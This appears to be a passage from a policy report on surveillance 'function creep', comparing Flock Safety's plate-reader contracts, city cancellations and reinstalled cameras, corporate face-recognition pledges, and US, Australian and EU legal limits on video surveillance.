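| Disclosure by Flock | When the law requires it, or on a "good faith belief" that it is reasonably necessary, for example in an emergency | When the law requires it, or when a government agency asks because of "imminent harm" |
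| Federal agencies | No specific clause | One switch turns off all federal sharing, and default settings cannot override it |
| New features | Flock decides which upgrades are "necessary or useful", for example to stay competitive | Flock may not remove or weaken the listed controls without written consent |
| Training AI models | Flock may use anonymised data, with no time limit | Only with the city manager's written approval |
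| Audit of Flock | No such right in the main terms | City may audit security, privacy and confidentiality |
| Deletion at the end | Flock returns, destroys or erases confidential data | Flock deletes the data and certifies this in writing |
| Removal of cameras | "at a commercially reasonable time period" | Within 60 days, after which the city may take them down and keep them |

A city that owns its records can object if Flock sells them, since both agreements forbid that. Ownership has little effect on who searches the records, which depends on the sharing settings. It may also cover less than a buyer expects, because Flock's drone terms with the City of Everett, Washington, exclude from the customer's data anything that Flock's services have processed, much as GE's contract with San Diego did. Read literally, the terms would let Flock own the label "red jacket" on the city's picture of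 a man wearing one.

The permitted-use clause resembles purpose limitation, but it mostly gives rights to Flock. If Monroe's officers use the cameras for another purpose, Flock can suspend their access. If a sheriff in Texas searches Monroe's cameras for an improper reason, Monroe cannot rely on the clause, because the sheriff has a separate agreement with Flock and none with Monroe, so the city can only stop sharing. Dunwoody's wording is broader and would allow "prevention of commercial harm".

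Monroe's upgrade clause lets the vendor decide which functions to add. Flock agreed that upgrades would not materially change the contract's terms, but a camera can gain a function without any change to those terms. 404 Media found Flock announcements that all its plate readers would be able to record live video by the end of 2025, with "No new hardware, no permits, no extra cost." Customers had to opt in, so a police department could decide to turn on video without going back to its council.

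Dunwoody's agreement is stronger here but has a gap. If the city orders a Flock service it did not already use, its signature counts as consent for Flock to use the city's data, including to train models, in connection with that service. On the night the council approved the agreement and its new limits, it also bought an emergency-call system and a $200,000 drone programme, according to Axios' *After delays and security concerns, Dunwoody approves Flock agreement* (2026).

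The case-number requirement also covers only the city's own officers. Dunwoody can require a case number and a reason for every search "by Customer", but not for searches by other agencies. A resident's records request had shown that the city was sharing plate data with more than 1,800 of them. The agreement also requires Flock to mask case numbers and other sensitive fields in the logs of outside searches, which makes it harder for residents to check those searches.

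Neither agreement promises any level of accuracy. Flock provides its services "as is", and Monroe's agreement excludes liability for "incomplete, corrupt, or inaccurate data". For other failures, Monroe could recover at most a year's fees unless it could show gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If a misread plate led officers to hold the wrong driver at gunpoint, the city would probably bear the cost.

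Both agreements also state that the purchase does not depend on "any oral or written comments made by Flock" about future features. A customer on these terms therefore could not claim a breach if Flock missed its published deadline for compulsory case codes. There is no public record of either city using its agreement to stop a new use of the cameras. To do so, a city needs staff who read the logs, a lawyer who knows the terms, and a council willing to end the contract.

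### Terms that the vendor can rewrite

Many Flock customers have no fixed agreement like these. They sign an order form that refers to terms on Flock's website, which the company can change. According to Have I Been Flocked, the December 2025 version excluded "the underlying raw Footage captured by the Flock Hardware" from customer data. A city on those terms would have owned less than Monroe did nine months earlier.

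Flock replaced that version on 16 February 2026. *The Deal has been Altered Further* (van Pelt, 2026) acknowledges that the new text removed the contradictions in the December terms but argues that it was worse overall. Stanley, of the ACLU, listed the changes over seven months. Flock had dropped its flat statement that it would not sell customer data and had gained a perpetual right to use that data to improve its services. Disputes had to go to private arbitration under Georgia law, and cities would find it harder to leave a contract when their council refused to fund it.

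Flock replied a day later, in *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update to Make Definitions Simpler* (2026), that customers still owned and controlled their data. Customers did keep formal ownership, but they could not end Flock's licence, which limited their control even if Flock never used the licence for anything they would object to.

In August 2026, after months of cancellations, Flock reversed some of these changes. Its chief legal officer writes in *Building on Trust* (Haley, 2026) that the terms again rule out selling customer data. Sharing it without the customer's authority is now on its face a breach of contract. Flock also dropped the clause that let it disclose data at a government agency's request to prevent imminent harm, and removed the restriction on customers leaving for lack of funding.

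Flock's changes to its standard terms do not apply to customers with negotiated agreements. Monroe's fixed contract protected it from the harsher February terms but also excludes the August improvements. If Dunwoody signed the posted text, its contract still has the imminent-harm clause that Flock has since removed from its standard terms.

A large buyer can hold out for better contract terms. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* reports that the Los Angeles police announced in July 2026 that they would not renew their Flock contract because of its terms on data ownership, and were still negotiating in September. Fortune (2026) reported that other customers were also seeking terms barring Flock from using their data. A town with three cameras has less leverage, and can probably protect itself best by copying a larger city's contract.

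### Promises that depend on the company

In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of the face comparison function in Rekognition, its image analysis service. In May 2021 it extended the halt indefinitely. The halt covered police departments' criminal investigations, except for finding missing people. It did not affect other customers or police use of Rekognition's other functions. In January 2024 a Justice Department inventory listed an FBI project that used the service to look for items such as weapons and nudity in images and video, which the halt did not forbid.

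Amazon's promise did more than many such promises, since it kept Rekognition out of one kind of police work for far longer than the year Amazon first announced. Police could still buy face recognition from Clearview AI, NEC or Idemia. Amazon put the halt into its service terms, so it could cut off a department that broke the rule. But someone wrongly arrested after a Rekognition match could not sue to enforce those terms, and Amazon can delete them.

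Axon's commitment was weaker from the start. In 2019 its independent ethics board advised against face recognition on body cameras, mainly because the technology was not reliable enough, and the company agreed not to sell it "at this time". Most of the board resigned in 2022 over a proposed drone armed with a Taser. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watchlist of about 7,000 people. The approximately 50 officers who took part received no alerts during their shifts, and staff reviewed the matches afterwards.

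Axon described the trial as early research and argued that accuracy had improved since 2019. Better accuracy would answer the ethics board's objection about reliability, but Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, objected that the company was going ahead without enough public debate or outside testing. Nobody could hold Axon to its 2019 decision. Alberta's privacy commissioner had power over the Edmonton police but not over that decision, and was still reviewing the force's privacy assessment when the trial began. Axon's promise delayed face recognition on its cameras by about six years.

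The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sometimes enforce a company's public promises by treating false statements to customers as deception. In 2024 it accused Verkada of failing to provide the security it had advertised, after an intruder accessed customers' cameras in 2021, including some in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. Verkada accepted an order requiring a security programme and outside assessments. This kind of enforcement works best against claims that were false when the company made them. It is much harder to accuse a company of deception if it openly changes its position, as Axon did.

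### Cancelling the contract

Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, including 90 in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). The group's director, Brian Hofer, whom police wrongly stopped at gunpoint in 2018, said 165 of them dropped it in 2026, which leaves 49 for the previous five years.

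Other groups have lower totals. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (OPB, 2026) reported that DeFlock, which campaigns against plate readers, had found at least 100 cities that had deactivated cameras or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies. The two figures come from the same two weeks in August, so the dates explain only part of the gap, and the rest probably reflects what each group found. Opposition crossed party lines. *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) described two Arizona cities, one leaning left and the other right, that ended their contracts on the same day.

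Flock told reporters that it had signed about ten new city partnerships in 2026 for every "nonrenewal", but did not give the number of new customers. If the ratio covered all 165 departures, Flock would have signed about 1,650 cities in eight months. The ratio may leave out cities that cancelled before their contracts expired, since Flock distinguishes cancellations from nonrenewals elsewhere. The 214 departures are about 4% of the more than 5,000 communities that Flock says it serves.

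Some cities dropped Flock even after the technical controls had improved. Flock told Santa Cruz, California, that it had switched off the national search for the state's agencies and added filters for immigration terms, but the council voted to leave, according to Fortune (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported that police in Flagstaff, Arizona, withdrew from both lookups, limited sharing to two local agencies and cut retention from 30 days to 14. Flagstaff dropped Flock a few months later.

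#### Cameras that came back

Cameras sometimes stay up after a city cancels its contract. Plymouth, a suburb of Minneapolis, had 16 permanent Flock cameras when its council voted on 22 September 2026 to stop using them. Kelley (2026), in *Plymouth is latest Minnesota city to ditch Flock cameras*, reported that council members thought the cameras were useful to their own police but worried about people outside the city getting the data. The mayor cast the only vote against.

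A month later the cameras were still up. The police chief, Eric Fadden, told The Drive that he had heard nothing from Flock for more than a week and had his staff disconnect the power cords. On 4 November a contractor was replacing one of the unplugged cameras because, he told the reporter, it was "broken". Fadden had not known about the work and sent staff to the site. This account comes from *Flock Just Replaced a Camera My City Banned and Unplugged* (Feder, 2026). Feder is the car reviewer whom police wrongly stopped in Minnesota that summer, so he has a grievance against Flock. But he photographed the work, and Fadden's statements support him on the main facts.

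Dayton, Minnesota, had a similar experience in September. Hunter (2026), in *Flock cameras reinstalled in Dayton despite city officials telling them not to*, described the city's programme as "on hold", while Feder wrote that the city had cancelled its contract. Flock had done the same elsewhere:

- In Evanston, Illinois, Flock put cameras back after the city had deactivated them, and the city issued a cease-and-desist order, according to Ban the Cams' *Flock contract termination talks persist after cameras reinstalled, city orders cease-and-desist* (2025), a campaign site's summary.
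- Cambridge, Massachusetts, removed 16 cameras in October 2025, and Flock's technicians installed two in late November. City of Cambridge's *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025) traces this to an old work order that Flock should have cancelled.
- In Grass Valley, California, Flock admitted reinstalling cameras after the police had cancelled the contract and taken them down. It blamed an automated system that had interpreted the missing cameras as a fault, as midian182, in *California city canceled Flock, removed its cameras*, reported.

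The automated fault system would explain most of these cases, including the "broken" camera in Plymouth, and carelessness is more likely than a plan to defy the cities. But Evanston's order came more than a year before the Plymouth incident, so Flock had plenty of time to connect its cancellation records to its repair system.

These reports are good evidence that cameras stayed up or came back, but much weaker evidence that they kept recording. Fadden unplugged Plymouth's cameras to be sure they were not working, and nobody has published records of plates the cameras read after the vote. The mayor of Verona, Wisconsin, was "100% certain" that his city's three cameras were still working after the contract ended. 404 Media's *Flock 'Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment'* reports that a Flock employee, speaking to Verona officials, was unsure whether the company could disable the cameras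 remotely. Flock had told the city not to remove them, so staff covered them with bin bags. The company attributed the confusion to Verona's decision not to renew the contract rather than cancel it early.

Contracts like Monroe's help explain the bags. Flock owns the cameras, the customer may not "remove, reposition, re-install, tamper with, alter, adjust" them, and Flock has no fixed deadline for removing them. A 60-day limit like Dunwoody's would solve much of this. Cambridge cited the reinstallation as a material breach when it terminated its contract.

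#### Did the cities buy something else?

No published count shows how many cities replaced Flock's plate readers with another company's. Secure Justice counts departures from Flock, but doesn't separate cities that switched vendors from those that gave up plate readers. The Institute for Justice (2026) tracks cancellations with all plate reader companies since the start of 2025, which is a better basis for an answer, but a city that cancels with one vendor can still sign with another.

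Cities have made different choices about plate readers. Denver's mayor announced in early 2026 that the city would replace its Flock readers with Axon's. Cambridge ended its Flock contract and announced a "thorough evaluation" of plate readers in the same statement. Austin let its contract end in June 2025, and after a shooting spree in 2026 its mayor said the technology could have helped police find the suspects sooner, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026).

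State orders also differ in whether they cover one vendor or all of them. Florida's transport department barred every make of plate reader from state highways on 31 August 2026, so switching suppliers is not an option there. Three days earlier, the governor of Texas had stopped state agencies from spending public money on cameras from one company, Flock.

Cancelling the contract stops a city from contributing new records, and can do so even if nobody has proved a breach. It can't recover records that other agencies have already copied, and a driver who leaves Plymouth may pass a Flock camera in the next town. To end the use completely, a city needs a deadline for removing the cameras, written proof of deletion, and a decision on whether the same rules apply to the next vendor.

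### Surveillance ordinances outside San Diego

Oakland's ordinance, the model for San Diego's, grew out of an earlier attempt at function creep. The city planned to expand its port's security centre into a citywide surveillance hub. After public opposition, the council confined the centre to the port in 2014 and later set up a privacy commission. The 2018 ordinance requires the council to approve surveillance technology and the rules for its use, and lets people sue the city over violations. In December 2025 the council approved a new $2.25 million Flock contract against the commission's advice. The ordinance made the arguments public but left the decision to the elected council, which could reject that advice.

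Police can get around such a law by using a private camera network, as in New Orleans. The city banned police use of face recognition in 2020. In 2022 it allowed searches for suspects in violent crimes, but officers had to send a still picture to trained examiners at a state centre and report their use of face recognition to the council. The Washington Post reported in May 2025 that police had instead been receiving automatic alerts on their phones from Project NOLA, a private non-profit with more than 200 face recognition cameras. The alerts had begun in early 2023 and contributed to dozens of arrests, and the police had left them out of their reports to the council.

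The superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before the article appeared. The ordinance had not prevented the new use or exposed it through its reporting duty. Reporters exposed it, although the ordinance gave them a clear rule for judging the police. The cameras belonged to a private organisation, which the ordinance did not regulate, and they kept running after the pause. An ordinance can close this gap if it covers information that officers receive from anyone else's system, and if someone outside the police checks arrest files for signs of such information.

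Voters and councils can also weaken an ordinance. San Francisco passed one of the strictest in 2019, but in March 2024 its voters approved a measure that lets police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before they need a policy for it. A review after a year is much less likely to prevent a new use than one done beforehand, because by then officers depend on the tool and can point to cases it helped solve. The same thing happened with the Danish burglars' DNA profiles.

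Berkeley, which also has a surveillance ordinance, is a better example of local oversight. A police audit in July 2025 found outside searches of the city's plate data with "ICE" or "CBP" listed as the reason, and the Berkeley Police Accountability Board traced them to the statewide lookup. The audit found these searches only after they had taken place. Los Angeles adopted a similar rule without a full ordinance in July 2026, when its police commission voted to require public comment and a commission vote on any new plate reader contract.

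### State limits on plate data

State laws apply to every police force in the state, but they have often failed when one agency runs searches for another. Minnesota limits license plate data to criminal investigations, but federal agencies obtained Flock data through local police for civil immigration enforcement, according to a Minnesota Star Tribune investigation that Kelley cited. The law had no effect until reporters checked the search logs against it.

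An August 2025 audit by the Illinois Secretary of State found that Flock had broken state law by giving US Customs and Border Protection access to local data. Flock disputed the finding, but Evanston cited the audit when it decided to end its contract with the company. The audit was effective because the Secretary of State could examine records without permission from the vendor or the local police.

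### Biometric consent in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 can stop a new use of biometric data before it starts, because a private company must first tell people in writing the "specific purpose and length of term" for which it collects a face scan or fingerprint, and get their written agreement. A shop that obtained consent to open a staff door by face recognition would need new consent to track the same employees around the building. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, without showing any other harm. In 2024 the state limited this to one payment per person, however many times a company scans them.

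The threat of lawsuits affects products before launch. When Ring introduced Familiar Faces, it left out Illinois, as well as Texas and Portland, Oregon, which have their own biometric laws. A courier in Chicago therefore has a protection that a courier in Atlanta lacks. The Illinois act also changed the business of Clearview AI, which had built a face database from pictures on the internet. To settle a lawsuit in 2022, the company agreed to stop selling access to most private companies in the United States and, for five years, to Illinois police.

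Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act exempts state and local government and contractors working for them, so it would not have stopped the New Orleans police. It covers face geometry, fingerprints and similar measurements, but not clothing or cars. A shop in Illinois can probably still search its footage for a person in a red jacket without asking anyone's permission.

### Bunnings and Kmart in Australia

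Australia regulates biometrics under its general privacy law rather than a dedicated statute, and its regulator has applied that law to two retail chains. The hardware chain Bunnings scanned the faces of everyone entering more than 60 stores between 2018 and 2021 and compared them with a list of people it considered a risk. It deleted faces that did not match within milliseconds. In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner found that even this brief capture counted as collecting sensitive information, and that Bunnings had done it without consent.

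Bunnings appealed, and in February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal partly agreed with it. The tribunal accepted that the company could use the technology for the limited purpose of dealing with serious retail crime and protecting staff and customers from violence. It upheld the findings that Bunnings had not properly told customers about the scanning and had not assessed the privacy risks beforehand. Under the decision, whether the scanning is lawful depends largely on its purpose, so a shop that used the same system to study its customers' habits could not rely on the decision.

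Kmart had a weaker reason for scanning faces. It wanted to catch people making fraudulent refund claims, so between 2020 and 2022 it scanned everyone who entered 28 stores and everyone at the returns counters. In September 2025 the commissioner ruled that this was unlawful and disproportionate, because the system did little to prevent fraud and collected the faces of many people whom nobody suspected.

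Both chains stopped scanning in 2022, years before any ruling, because the consumer group CHOICE had publicized the practice and the regulator had opened investigations. The regulator fined neither company but ordered both not to repeat the practice. Such an order probably deters a household name more than a small shop.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has banned several uses of video understanding systems since February 2025. Companies may not build face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from CCTV or the internet. Employers and schools may not use software to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not identify people by their faces in public places in real time, unless national law allows it for narrow purposes such as finding a kidnapped child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. Fines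 can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The act also has a rule that closely fits function creep. A system's "intended purpose" is the use that its provider specifies, including in sales material. If an organisation changes that purpose so that the system falls into the act's high-risk category, the organisation takes on the provider's legal duties, which include testing, documentation and human oversight. Suppose a warehouse buys software to count pallets and then uses it to evaluate workers. The employer would have to show that the system was accurate enough for judging people, and that evidence is usually missing after a change of use.

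Those duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them for this category to December 2027. Their effect will also depend on how vendors describe their products, because a company that advertises software to find "anything you can describe" has declared a very wide intended purpose. Searches by clothing or height will probably fall outside the strictest rules, which concern biometric data.

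National legislatures can widen police powers in areas the AI Act leaves open. France's RIPOST law extended the country's trial of algorithmic video surveillance and increased the retention period for licence plate records to one year. According to La Quadrature du Net, officers can now consult the history of these records outside a judicial investigation, and intelligence services can use algorithms to analyse people's journeys. French plate records may therefore be kept far longer than Flock's current default of seven days.

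### Veesion: unlawful and still on sale

Veesion, a French company, sells software that analyzes footage from a shop's existing cameras for gestures associated with theft, such as putting an item into a bag. La Quadrature du Net reports that the Conseil d'État, in June 2024, and CNIL have both found this kind of software unlawful, and that shops continue to install it on a large scale.

The main difference from Ring in Illinois is enforcement. French shoppers have a strong data protection law, but it offers no fixed payment that would make it worthwhile for thousands of them to sue. CNIL would have to inspect shops one by one or act against the company, and a shopkeeper who loses stock every week has an obvious reason to risk using the software. Its supporters argue that retail theft is a serious problem and that the law should change. Paul Midy, a member of parliament, has tried to change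 it, most recently through the failed amendment to the RIPOST bill.

The law has therefore neither prevented nor stopped the new use. Some shops do comply with the duty to inform customers, by hanging posters at the entrance that announce the software. La Quadrature du Net asks shoppers who see one to tell the manager that the system is illegal and to complain to CNIL.
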